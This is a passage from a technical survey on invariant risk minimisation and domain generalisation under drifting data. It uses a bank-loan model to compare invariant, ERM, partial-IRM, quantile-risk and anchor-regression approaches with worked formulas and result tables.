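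They tested this on data with five causes and five effects of the label, where the correct weight on every effect is zero. When the training environments had noise parameters of 0.2 and 2, the average squared weight that IRMv1 put on the effects was 0.205. It rose to 0.464 with parameters of 0.2 and 1, and to 0.686 with 0.2 and 0.6.

More data can compensate, but only up to a point. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derived the sample size at which recovery becomes possible in a linear model with normally distributed data, where the label shifts the non-invariant features by different amounts in different environments. The required size per environment is proportional to

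k(d − k) / (E·γ²),

where k of the d dimensions are invariant, E is the number of environments and γ measures how much the environments differ. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. If those shifts are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the environments vary in every non-invariant direction.

Methods that test subsets of features have a similar threshold. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) reports that below a certain sample size these tests accept non-invariant sets, and that tuning cannot fix this. A bank that treats successive years as its environments will often have too few samples for the test, because slow drift makes neighbouring years alike.

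### Penalties that suppress invariant features

Identification can also fail in the other direction, when a penalty removes information that would have stayed reliable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this over-invariance in *DivIL*. They define an over-invariant model as one that keeps only part of the invariant features, where that part predicts the label as well as the whole set in training but not at test time. Their definition of invariant features assumes the strong form of sufficiency, which rules out information loss.

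Their evidence comes partly from a synthetic task with eight invariant and eight non-invariant inputs. The invariant inputs all have the same average distance from zero but different amounts of noise. The researchers trained small networks with IRMv1 and a related penalty, then set all but a few inputs to zero and measured the size of the network's representation. Some invariant inputs produced a much weaker response than others. But even the noisiest invariant input identifies the label at least 97% of the time on its own, so a network loses little in training by ignoring several of them. A network trained without any penalty might do the same, so the uneven responses alone do not show that the penalty caused them.

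Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, give a more exact account of when a penalty does this damage. In a simple two-layer linear model, let a be a feature's association with the label, g its sensitivity to the environment and m the strength of ordinary weight decay. One class of penalties removes the feature completely once the penalty strength exceeds

(a²/m − m) / g.

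If m = 0.1, a shortcut with a = 0.8 and g = 1 disappears at a penalty strength of 6.3, while an invariant feature with a = 0.5 and a measured g of 0.01 remains up to 240. Any strength between those values removes the shortcut and keeps the invariant feature. But a small sample can make an invariant feature look sensitive to the environment. If its measured g were 0.5, it would disappear at 4.8, before the shortcut does. In the paper's simulations, invariant features were damaged at lower penalty strengths with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. The formula does not apply directly to IRMv1, whose penalty mostly shrinks features without removing them and can cause sharp drops at high strengths.

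In an extreme case, Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape predicted the wrong label for exactly 25% of images. To imitate sampling error, they changed those rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and made similarly small changes for colour. Requiring a slope of exactly zero then left only the rule that predicts zero for every image. A moderate penalty is less fragile, but there is no accepted way to choose its strength from the training environments alone.

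### Limits on computation

Even with enough varied data, finding the invariant features may take too long. Gu and colleagues studied the linear case with two environments, assuming it is known exactly how the features and the label vary together. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of features unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A similar result holds when the data determine the best invariant set. These results concern the worst case, and the same paper gives an efficient method for problems with additional structure.

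In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues found a related barrier for fast algorithms. They assume that, on typical instances, it is hard to find a hidden direction that predicts a response and involves only a few of many inputs. Work on planted clique, a well-known graph problem, motivates this assumption but does not prove it. In each environment, they take data from this problem and add one feature, equal to the label times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. The hidden direction is then the invariant part. An exhaustive search can find it from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that came close would contradict the assumption. The result holds even with only two environments.

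In this construction, the changing feature is easy to detect, but the predictive direction is hard to find, and the assumption already makes it hard to find without the added feature. The theorem is therefore more about the difficulty of finding invariant information than about the difficulty of removing a shortcut. In separate simulations, mostly with four invariant features among 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

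### A test for reading experiments

To measure how much the non-invariant features add to accuracy, an experiment should compare a model that can use only invariant features with one that also uses the others. The experimenter can restrict the first model by removing the colour from images, or by generating the data and supplying only the invariant inputs. Both models should have the same training examples and the same amount of tuning.

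Colored MNIST shows why IRM's score is a poor substitute for the accuracy of a classifier that uses only invariant features. In the original experiment, the greyscale model was about six points more accurate than IRM at test time. Neither was meant to use colour, so the loss of colour information cannot explain the difference. Discarding colour accounts for a separate gap, the 15 points between the best possible rule based on shape and a rule that knows how colour is linked to the label at test time. IRM's score was also somewhat inflated because, as Kamath and colleagues note, the original experiment used test accuracy to help choose IRM's settings.

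How much accuracy a method loses by failing to find the invariant features can depend heavily on the amount of training data. In Zhou and colleagues' version of the task, IRM scored 72.0% with 500 training images and a greyscale model scored 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0% and 93.0%. Because the greyscale model has an easier input, they also trained a model on coloured images with an explicit instruction to suppress colour. It scored 74.5% with 500 images, which suggests that most of the ten-point gap between IRM and the greyscale model arose because colour is hard to suppress with so little data, even when the method specifies what to suppress.

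Low accuracy in the training environments is just as ambiguous. A model loses accuracy there if it correctly ignores colour, which was useful in training, but also if it fails to use some of the shape information. The greyscale model is again the reference point. In the original experiment it was 2.7 points more accurate than IRM in training, so IRM probably made poorer use of shape. Between training and test, only the rule for the colours changed, yet IRM's accuracy fell by 3.9 points, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale model. IRM was probably still using colour to some extent as well.

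## The argument that changing features carry label information worth using

Suppose the bank's search for invariant features succeeds. It has the best possible classifier based on the income score, and still loses whatever the occupation score could have added. Xie and colleagues argue that a model for data that evolve over time should not accept this loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. When environments evolve along an order such as time, a feature whose link to the label changes is still correlated with the label in each environment.
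2. Invariant methods give such a feature no weight. In the two-feature loan model, their classifier has a weight of 2μc/σc² on the income score and 0 on the occupation score.
3. In every environment, some classifier that uses both features has a lower risk than the best classifier that uses only the invariant one.
4. A model for evolving data should therefore learn both kinds of feature.

Xie and colleagues state step 3 as Theorem 1 and prove a more general version, Theorem 5, in an appendix.

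### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 5 applies to a single environment in which the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the features. It assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and that every subset of the features makes a nonzero contribution to the log-odds with positive probability. Under these assumptions, a classifier that keeps the correct weights for some features and drops the rest has strictly higher expected logistic loss than the Bayes classifier, which outputs the true probability of the label given all the features.

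Logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the label that occurred. The proof uses the fact that, for any applicant, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If an applicant will repay with probability 0.9, predicting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.325, while predicting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.441. The restricted classifier predicts the wrong probability whenever the dropped features contribute to the log-odds, so it does worse on a positive share of applicants and no better on the others.

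In the loan model, the two scores are independent given the label, so the best classifier based on income alone gives income the same weight as the Bayes classifier does. Theorem 5 therefore covers the best invariant classifier, and Theorem 1 follows. In its informal wording, Theorem 1 applies to "any" environment, but the assumptions of Theorem 5 exclude years when μt is zero, because the occupation score then contributes nothing. The theorem is also symmetric, in that a classifier using only occupation has a higher loss than the Bayes classifier too. The argument therefore does not favour changing features over invariant ones.

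Rosenfeld and colleagues had published almost the same lemma in 2020, but used it to help prove that IRM can select the wrong representation when there are too few environments. They also noted that the best invariant predictor differs from the Bayes classifier, which uses any informative non-invariant feature. They still wanted the invariant predictor because they aimed to minimise worst-case risk, so they disagree with Xie and colleagues about the aim, not the mathematics.

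The lemma is also closely connected to sufficiency. Adding zt to zc lowers the best possible logistic loss by the conditional mutual information I(y; zt | zc), which measures how much zt reduces uncertainty about the label once zc is known. This quantity is zero exactly when the invariant features are sufficient in that environment.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) made an earlier version of the argument, in terms of information, in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*. In their example, a classifier must tell dogs from fish in sketches and photographs. Both show the animal's shape, but only the photographs have a background, such as a house or the ocean. Bui and colleagues assume that features specific to one environment carry a positive amount of information ε about the label that the other environment lacks, and they prove that a representation restricted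 to what the environments share has ε less information about the label. The conclusion is close to the assumption, and it concerns an environment already in the training data. They concede that there is "no guarantee" that such information is relevant in a new environment.

They also define invariance more strictly than IRM does, by requiring the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. This causes additional errors when the label's frequency differs between environments. Suppose 20% of borrowers default in one year and 40% in another. A classifier based on such a representation predicts default equally often in both years, so its error rates for the two years must add up to at least 20 percentage points. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) gives a general lower bound on the error when the environment carries information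 about the label. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that features of this kind raise the training loss. Neither result applies directly to IRM, which lets the distribution of the invariant features change as long as their relation to the label does not.

### The gain in the loan model

The loan model shows how large the improvement can be. Since the two scores are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds of repayment add up:

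2μc·zc/σc² + 2μt·zt/σt².

The best rule predicts repayment when this sum is positive. If all the means and standard deviations are 1, that happens when zc + zt is above zero. Among repaid loans, zc + zt is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2. The rule is therefore right for Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 92.1% of repaid loans and, by symmetry, the same share of defaults, where Φ is now the standard normal distribution function rather than IRM's representation. A rule that uses income alone is right for Φ(1) ≈ 84.1% of loans, so using both features reduces the mistakes per 100 loans from about 16 to 8.

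For other values of the parameters, the same calculation gives

accuracy = Φ(√(μc²/σc² + μt²/σt²)).

In the next table, μc, σc and σt stay at 1 while the link strength of the occupation score varies. In every row, the bank is assumed to know μt and weight the score correctly.

| μt | Best rule: predict repayment if positive | Accuracy | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | zc | 84.1% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | zc + 0.5zt | 86.8% | 0.30 |
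| 1 | zc + zt | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| −1 | zc − zt | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| 2 | zc + 2zt | 98.7% | 0.03 |

When the link strength μt is small, the gain is roughly proportional to its square. A link strength of 0.1 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a real feature can satisfy the theorem and still add too little to justify estimating its weight. The sign of μt doesn't affect the gain, provided the bank knows it.

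### Lower loss without higher accuracy

An extra feature improves accuracy only if it sometimes changes the class predicted from the other features. With all parameters at 1, adding the occupation score to the income score changes the predicted class on about 13% of loans. It corrects a mistake on 10.7% of loans and introduces one on 2.7%, which accounts for the eight-point gain. On the remaining loans, it changes the predicted probability, and therefore the logistic loss, but not the predicted class.

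Theorem 5 therefore has an extra condition for accuracy. There must be a positive probability that the dropped features' contribution to the log-odds is larger in magnitude than the kept features' contribution and has the opposite sign. The loan model always meets this condition when μt is not zero, because normally distributed scores have no upper or lower limit, so a bad enough occupation score can outweigh any good income score.

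When features have only a few possible values, a changing feature may never be strong enough to alter the prediction. In Colored MNIST, digit shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time, so it shifts the log-odds by log 3 in one direction or the other. If colour agrees with the label in a proportion q of images, it shifts the log-odds by log(q/(1 − q)). When shape and colour disagree, colour can outweigh shape only if its shift is larger than log 3 in size, which requires q to be above 75% or below 25%. The best achievable accuracy is the largest of 75%, q and 1 − q, so colour can help in all three original environments, where q is 80%, 90% and 10%.

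Suppose instead that q is 60%. A classifier that uses colour with this value of q gives the label suggested by the shape a probability of 82% when colour agrees and 67% when it disagrees. Without colour, the probability would be 75% in both cases. Using colour lowers the best logistic loss from 0.562 to 0.547, but the classifier still always picks the label that the shape suggests, so its accuracy stays at 75%. Xie and colleagues overlook this case when they write, in discussing their theorem, that dropping features raises the risk under either loss.

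The better probabilities can still be valuable. A bank that approves loans only when the chance of repayment is above 70% would approve a borrower at 82% and reject one at 67%, and a bank that charges riskier borrowers more would offer the two different rates. This benefit may not show up in accuracy at all when defaults are rare. If a feature separates borrowers with a 10% risk of default from those with a 30% risk, repayment is still the most likely outcome for both groups, so the feature adds nothing to accuracy.

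### Existence and learnability

The classifier in Theorem 1 differs for each environment. To build next year's version, the bank needs next year's μt, but in evolving domain generalisation it has no data from next year. So although the theorem guarantees that a good classifier exists, it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it in time.

Two imaginary histories show the difference. In one, μt is 1 in even years and −1 in odd years, while in the other, a fair coin toss decides each year's value. Theorem 1 applies to both, and in every year of either history some classifier is 92.1% accurate. In the alternating history, a bank that notices the pattern can reach 92.1% by using zc + zt in even years and zc − zt in odd years. In the coin-toss history, no rule chosen before the year begins can have an expected accuracy above 84.1%. Averaged over the two possible values of μt, occupation scores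 have the same distribution among repaid loans as among defaults, so the bank gains nothing from them.

*Prospective Learning* (2024) defines two kinds of learnability for problems where the best classifier changes over time. A problem is strongly learnable if some learner's risk can come arbitrarily close to that of the optimal learner, and weakly learnable if some learner can do better than chance. ERM that ignores time can fail by both standards. For example, if the bank had only the occupation score in the alternating history, pooling equal numbers of even and odd years would make the score look useless, and the classifier would do no better than guessing. A learner that also used the date could be right 84.1% of the time.

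The coin-toss history also explains why Theorem 1 does not contradict the minimax theorem that supports discarding changing features. In the minimax argument, the bank chooses one rule and then faces whatever environment comes, whereas in Theorem 1 it chooses the rule after the environment is given. Both theorems hold for the same loan model, even with no restriction on how μt may change.

The proof doesn't use time, either. Step 1 of the argument refers to evolving data, but the proof uses only the correlation within each environment. It applies equally to unrelated hospitals and successive years, and to links that have reversed and links that have weakened slightly. It therefore gives no reason to treat gradual drift differently from arbitrary shift. Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires a further premise, that the learner can know the new link well enough to give the feature a useful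 weight.

### Knowing the new link

Xie and colleagues do assume in their model that each year's μt depends on earlier values, and their method, MISTS, tries to learn this dependence. But they do not use this assumption in the theorem, and they do not say how accurate the forecast of μt must be for the occupation score to help.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Evolving Domain Generalization* that capturing the pattern of change is "hopeless if it varies arbitrarily". For example, most people would expect about 400 to follow 100, 202 and 301, but they would have no good guess after −20, 1300 and 4.

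To make this exact, they consider a mapping that takes the distribution of one environment and predicts that of the next. They measure its error at each step by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The best mapping is the one whose largest error is smallest. A series of environments is λ-consistent if this mapping's errors at any two steps differ by at most λ. For a loss with a limited range, they derive a bound of the form

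risk in the next environment ≤ risk on its predicted distribution + K(√D + √λ),

where D is the mapping's average error over past steps and K depends on the range of the loss. The reasoning is simple. If past predictions were accurate and the next can be only slightly worse, a classifier trained on the predicted distribution will also do well on the real one.

In this bound, λ can be near zero even for a link that moves a long way every year, as long as it always moves by the same rule. Collecting more years of data does not shrink the λ term, and the bank cannot observe λ, because λ also covers the step into the coming year. The premise is therefore partly an assumption that the future will be about as predictable as the past. If the bank forecasts that μt will be 1, the occupation score can add at most eight points of accuracy, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if its last term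 is smaller than eight points.

Xie and colleagues object that real data do not always change by a consistent rule. This is a fair criticism of the assumption, but it also weakens their own inference that a good classifier can be used because it exists. Even a more flexible forecasting model needs some pattern that continues into the next environment.

He and colleagues raise a different objection, about which changing features a model should use. They argue that earlier methods for evolving data, including the one by Xie and colleagues, can rely on any statistical association with the label. Their example is Caltran, a set of images from a fixed traffic camera, where the task is to detect whether a vehicle is present. Most of the images with vehicles were taken in the daytime, and most of those without were taken in the evening or at night. A model trained on these images tended to judge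 by the lighting, reporting a vehicle in daytime images and none in night-time ones.

Their own causal model divides changing features into causes of the label and spurious factors such as lighting. It assumes that the spurious factors add no information about the label once the static causes, the changing causes and the current form of the causal mechanism are known. This is the sufficiency assumption again, applied to a larger set of features than the invariant ones. If it holds, a classifier loses nothing by ignoring lighting. In practice, a classifier may detect vehicles imperfectly, especially in the dark, and lighting could then improve its predictions while traffic keeps the same daily pattern. Using only causal features therefore makes the classifier less likely to rely on a fragile shortcut, but may also reduce its accuracy.

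### Partial invariance

Choraria and colleagues make a related argument about concept drift, but instead of forecasting the new link, they look for training environments that resemble the new environment. They illustrate this with their example y = x1 + c·x2 + noise, in which the sign of c depends on the environment and IRM keeps only x1. The full version adds a third feature, x3, which is an effect of the label and equals y plus noise of variance 1. The variance σ² of x1, x2 and the noise in y can differ between environments.

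To see why IRM drops x2, consider the prediction a1·x1 + a2·x2. The slope of its squared error, as one scales the whole prediction up or down, is proportional to

a1(a1 − 1) + a2(a2 − c).

IRM requires this to be zero in every training environment. If both values of c occur, subtracting one equation from the other leaves a2 = 0. Choraria and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of changing features, assuming that in at least one training environment the label does not depend on any of them. They also ran a simulation with ten invariant inputs and ten that affected the label in two environments but not in two others. IRM suppressed the second set, although they were causes of the label.

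The proposed remedy, partial invariance, applies IRM only within a group of similar environments. If c is +1 throughout the group, x2 has the same link to the label in every environment, so IRM can keep x2. The best weight on x3 still changes with σ², so IRM can discard x3. The method also requires knowing, at test time, which group the new environment belongs to.

With σ² = 1, using x2 with the right sign lowers the expected squared error from 2 to 1, and adding x3 with the correct weight lowers it further, to 0.5. The reasoning of Xie and colleagues implies that x3 should be used too, whereas Choraria and colleagues treat it as a spurious feature to remove. Partial invariance is a compromise that recovers part of the lost information and needs less knowledge about the new environment than the Bayes classifier does.

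The theory behind the grouping assumes an oracle, a source of outside information about which environments are similar. Each environment draws the weights of its changing features at random, and the oracle picks out the environments that differ from a reference environment in at most δ weights. In an example with 20 features and a δ of 2, the weight of the wanted feature has fewer than half as many possible values as the weights of the other changing features. If the group also includes an environment where those other features have no effect, IRM on a group of five environments recovers the wanted feature with probability at least 75%. For a group of 20, the guarantee falls to 32%, because a larger group is more likely to include an environment where the wanted feature's weight has changed. Without outside information, the work of finding the right group grows exponentially with the number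 of environments. For data ordered in time, Choraria and colleagues suggest using the most recent years instead of an oracle.

Choraria and colleagues add that ERM would probably beat both ordinary and partial IRM in this simplified setting, where the inputs are the causes of the label. In the example with x1 and x2, if c is +1 in three quarters of environments and σ² is the same in all of them, ERM gives x2 a weight of 0.5. Its average squared error in new environments drawn in the same proportions is 1.75σ², compared with 2σ² for ordinary IRM. ERM loses this advantage if the two signs are equally common, because it then gives x2 no weight either. Choraria and colleagues defend the invariance constraint for more complex data, where ERM may also use features that are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it.

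The experiments tested partial invariance on three tasks whose data are ordered by time. The first was to predict the prices of houses built from 1970 to 2010 after training on houses built from 1910 to 1970. The second was to label technical terms in computer science papers from 2010 to 2016 after training on papers from 1980 to 2009. The third was to identify which of two conferences published a paper from 2018 to 2020 after training on papers from 2006 to 2017. The table compares training on all the training years with training on only the recent ones.

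| Task and measure | ERM, all years | ERM, recent years | IRM, all years | IRM, recent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error (lower is better) | 0.475 | 0.431 | 0.522 | 0.427 |
| Technical terms, accuracy | 80.0% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| Conference, accuracy | 86.2% | 87.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% |

IRM was worse than ERM on every task when it used all the years, as one would expect if the full set of environments forced it to discard useful features. Restricting the years helped both methods, but it helped IRM more. With the same recent years, the two were nearly equal on average. On the text tasks, the gap between them was smaller than the variation between training runs. IRM had a clearer advantage in the worst test decade for house prices, where its error was 0.873 and ERM's was 0.963.

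Most of the improvement over ERM's original scores may therefore come from using recent data rather than from the invariance constraint. Recent data also resemble the test data in other ways, such as vocabulary, so these experiments do not isolate the value of features whose link to the label has changed. The choice of years also affected accuracy on the technical-terms task, where training IRM on 2000–2009 gave the 80.7% in the table, but training it on 1990–2009 gave 79.5%, no better than using all the years.

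Discarding old environments also leaves less data. Choraria and colleagues therefore tried a variant that minimises the loss over all the years but applies the invariance constraint only to recent ones. It reached 81.2% on technical terms, the best result for that task, but its error on house prices was 0.490, worse than ordinary ERM's.

Grouping did not consistently help on another task, telling cats from dogs when outdoor cats and indoor dogs were rare in training but as common as the other groups in the test. When these rare groups made up 12% of the training images, ERM scored 81.6%, ordinary IRM 63.8%, and three versions of partial IRM between 68.1% and 73.7%. When they made up 1%, ERM scored 74.4%, ordinary IRM 72.5%, and the partial versions between 62.9% and 68.7%.

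## How far the link can drift before the feature does harm

Even if the bank trains its classifier on recent years, the link strength may have changed by the time the classifier is used. A feature can still improve predictions when the classifier has its link strength slightly wrong. In the loan model, we can calculate how large this error can be before the bank would do better without the occupation score.

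### The break-even point

Let m be the link strength that the bank assumes for the occupation score and a the true one, and set all the standard deviations to 1. The bank predicts repayment when μc·zc + m·zt is positive. Among repaid loans, this sum is normally distributed with mean μc² + m·a and variance μc² + m², so

accuracy = Φ((μc² + m·a) / √(μc² + m²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The income score alone gives an accuracy of Φ(μc). For positive m, the occupation score therefore helps when

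a > μc·(√(μc² + m²) − μc) / m.

With μc = m = 1, the right-hand side is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so the link can lose more than half its strength before the bank would do better to ignore occupation.

The next table shows what happens if the bank sets its weights when the link strength is 1 and never updates them, while the true strength falls by 0.2 a year. The last column gives the accuracy of a bank that always knows the true strength. Using income alone gives 84.1% accuracy every year.

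| Year | True link strength | Accuracy with frozen weights | Accuracy with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 83.9% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80.2% | 84.6% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Failing to update the classifier lowers its accuracy by less than a point in the second and third years. In the fourth year, the frozen classifier falls behind the invariant one, but only by 0.2 points. If the bank makes the same number of loans each year, the frozen classifier gets 84.9% of them right over the whole period, which is still slightly better than the invariant classifier despite the poor final years.

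The break-even point depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the feature. If the bank assumes a link strength of 0.5, the break-even point is 0.236, or 47% of the assumed value; if it assumes 2, the break-even point is 0.618, or 31%. As the assumed strength m grows, the classifier gets closer to using occupation alone, which beats income alone whenever a exceeds μc.

A bank that expects the link to weaken can therefore protect itself by giving the feature less weight than was best on past data. Suppose the link strength has been 1 but the bank sets m to 0.5. If the link holds, accuracy is 91.0%, only 1.1 points below the best possible. If the link vanishes, accuracy is 81.4%, compared with 76.0% at full weight. If the link reverses to −1, accuracy is 67.3%, compared with 50% at full weight.

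At full weight, the frozen classifier has a higher logistic loss than the invariant classifier once a falls below about 0.46, but it remains more accurate until a falls to about 0.41. Between these values, its probabilities are overconfident, and logistic loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

For squared error, the break-even point has a simpler form. In the example from Choraria and colleagues, let x2 have variance 1 and let its true weight be any number a, so that the label is x1 + a·x2 + noise. A rule's excess error is its expected squared error minus that of the best rule for the environment. This is (a − m)² for a rule that gives x2 the weight m, and a² for a rule that drops x2. For positive m, the feature helps when (a − m)² < a², which simplifies to a > m/2, so the break-even point is half the assumed weight, however useful x1 is.

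### Average risk and worst-case risk

The break-even point determines which classifier is better in a given year. To choose a classifier for many possible years, the bank also has to decide how to weigh good years against bad ones.

Suppose the true weight of x2 is +1 in 90% of environments and −1 in the other 10%. The table gives the excess error for three fixed weights.

| Weight on x2 | True weight is +1 | True weight is −1 | Average |
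|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discard) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |

A weight of 0.8 has the lowest average error, and ERM would learn it given enough data in these proportions. Discarding x2 nearly triples the average error, from 0.36 to 1, but reduces the worst case from 3.24 to 1. That reduction is good reason to discard x2 if one very bad year would bankrupt the lender. A lender that can spread its losses over many years has good reason to choose 0.8.

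For any distribution of the true weight, the average excess error of a fixed weight is the variance of the true weight plus the squared distance between the fixed weight and the average true weight. Discarding the feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so using the average true weight instead reduces the average excess error by the square of that average. There is no reduction only if the average is zero, as in the case that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used to justify discarding.

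A worst-case goal does not always favour discarding the feature, either. In the loan model, suppose the bank is sure that the link strength a will not fall below a positive value L. For any positive m, accuracy is lowest when a equals L, and choosing m = L maximises that lowest accuracy. If L is 0.5, this rule is right for at least 86.8% of loans in every permitted year, compared with 84.1% for income alone. Discarding occupation is the best worst-case choice only if the permitted link strengths include zero or both signs. The minimax theorem for invariant features relies on the zero case, an environment in which every other relation has vanished.

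### Quantile risk minimisation

The bank could aim for a low error in most environments, rather than on average or in the worst case. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) assume that training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution. Each classifier then has a distribution of risks across environments, and the method minimises the α-quantile of that distribution. With α = 0.9, it minimises the risk level that a classifier stays at or below in 90% of environments. Setting α to 0.5 targets the typical case, and setting it to 1 targets the worst case.

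A quantile of the excess error does not depend on how large the error is in the environments beyond it. In the example where the weight of x2 reverses in 10% of environments, any α from 0.5 to 0.9 gives x2 its full weight of 1, because the excess error is then zero in the other 90%. Any higher α gives x2 a weight of 0, so a small change in α can determine whether the classifier uses x2 at all.

A tail average, the mean risk over the worst fraction of environments, changes more gradually. It is known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the same example, minimising the average over the worst half of environments gives x2 a weight of 0.6, and minimising it over the worst fifth gives x2 a weight of 0.

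The highest risks are hard to estimate from only a few training environments, so Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the training risks to extend the estimated distribution beyond the largest risk observed. As α approaches 1, their method penalises differences in risk between environments more heavily. They prove that, under certain conditions, it recovers the causal predictor in the limit.

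Eastwood and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a cause X1 of variance 1, a label Y equal to X1 plus noise of variance 2, and an effect X2 equal to Y plus more noise. The standard deviation of the noise in X2 varies between environments, with a median of 1. At that median, the best rule that uses both features has an expected squared error of 0.67, compared with 2 for the cause alone. With the weights of that rule fixed, its error rises above 2 only when the standard deviation of the noise in X2 exceeds 2. As Eastwood and colleagues raised α towards 1, the weight on X2 fell towards zero, so the risk varied less between environments but was higher in ordinary ones.

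Another test of the method used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera is an environment. The training data came from 243 cameras and the test data from 48 others. The table gives the risk across the test cameras; lower is better.

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
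| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

IRM, which seeks invariance, did better than ERM at the 90th percentile but worse on average and on the worst camera. The quantile method also improved the mean, which its objective does not target. The researchers suggest that the test cameras may be unrepresentative, since there are few of them and such benchmarks tend to choose harder test environments. In a second experiment, on molecules, ERM had the lowest mean risk, at 0.051. The quantile method with α = 0.99 had a mean of 0.053 but reduced the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16.

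The assumption that environments are independent draws is a problem when data drift. If the link strengths in the table kept falling at the same pace for a seventh year, a would reach −0.2 and the frozen classifier's accuracy would fall to 71.4%, lower than in any earlier year. Quantiles of the past six years' risks would therefore understate the seventh year's risk. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that independence is rarely realistic and leave the use of time order to future work.

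### Anchor regression

Another approach is to limit the size of the shifts that a model must withstand. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for linear models. An anchor is a recorded variable, such as the hospital or the year, that influences the data but is not influenced by the other variables in the model. Bühlmann suggests using blocks of consecutive time points as environments for economic data, and these blocks could also serve as anchors.

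When the anchor is a set of environments, anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σ_e w_e·[σ_e²(b) + γ·μ_e(b)²].

Here w_e is environment e's share of the data, μ_e(b) is the average prediction error in that environment, and σ_e²(b) is the variance of the errors around that average. A model that predicts losses too low in one year and too high in the next has large values of μ_e(b)². The number γ sets how heavily the method penalises them:

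- At γ = 0, the method ignores each environment's average error and fits only the variation within environments.
- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares.
- As γ goes to infinity, the average error must be zero in every environment, if any coefficients can achieve that.

As γ goes to infinity, the coefficient approaches one that is fully invariant to the shifts seen in training. This limit is also the causal coefficient if the anchor affects the label only through the features, the anchor is unrelated to the hidden causes, and there are enough kinds of shift.

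The main theorem links γ to the size of future shifts. It assumes a linear model with fixed coefficients, in which a change of environment adds a constant to some variables and so also changes the variables that depend on them. For any b, the objective equals the highest expected squared error over a particular set of shifts. If all the training shifts lie along one direction, this set includes every shift in that direction up to √γ times the root mean square of the training shifts, or twice the root mean square when γ is 4.

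Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with one feature X, a label Y, a hidden cause H of both, and an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance 1. For a bank, X could be a borrower's debt, Y the loss on the loan, H an unrecorded hardship that increases both, and A a credit policy that raises or lowers debt. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives about 1.67 because high debt is also a sign of hardship. The anchor regression coefficient is 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

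At test time, X shifts by a constant t instead of A. The table gives the expected squared error under these equations.

| Shift t | γ = 0 (coefficient 2) | γ = 1 (coefficient 1.67) | γ = 5 (coefficient 1.29) | γ → ∞ (coefficient 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
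| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same high error at every shift. Least squares has lower error until the shift exceeds 2, twice its size in training, and anchor regression with γ = 5 has lower error until the shift exceeds 3.46. Full invariance is optimal only against shifts with no upper limit, and it reduces accuracy under moderate ones.

The causal coefficient offers no protection if the hidden cause shifts. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden cause, H, instead of X. The causal coefficient had a higher error than all three alternatives, including least squares, at every size of shift.

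Anchor regression covers only some of the ways a link can change. In the example with debt, the average Y among cases with X = x is 2x − t, so a shift moves the line relating Y to X up or down but leaves its slope at 2. This is concept shift, but it cannot make the slope change sign, so the theorem does not cover reversals like the one in Colored MNIST. The general argument that protecting against larger changes reduces accuracy under smaller ones also applies to the loan model, where the strength of the link itself drifts.

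If the features, label and anchor are jointly normal and the anchor is a single continuous variable, anchor regression also minimises a quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor, and γ determines which quantile. Setting γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile, while least squares, with γ = 1, minimises roughly the 68th.

### Rare shifts and new directions

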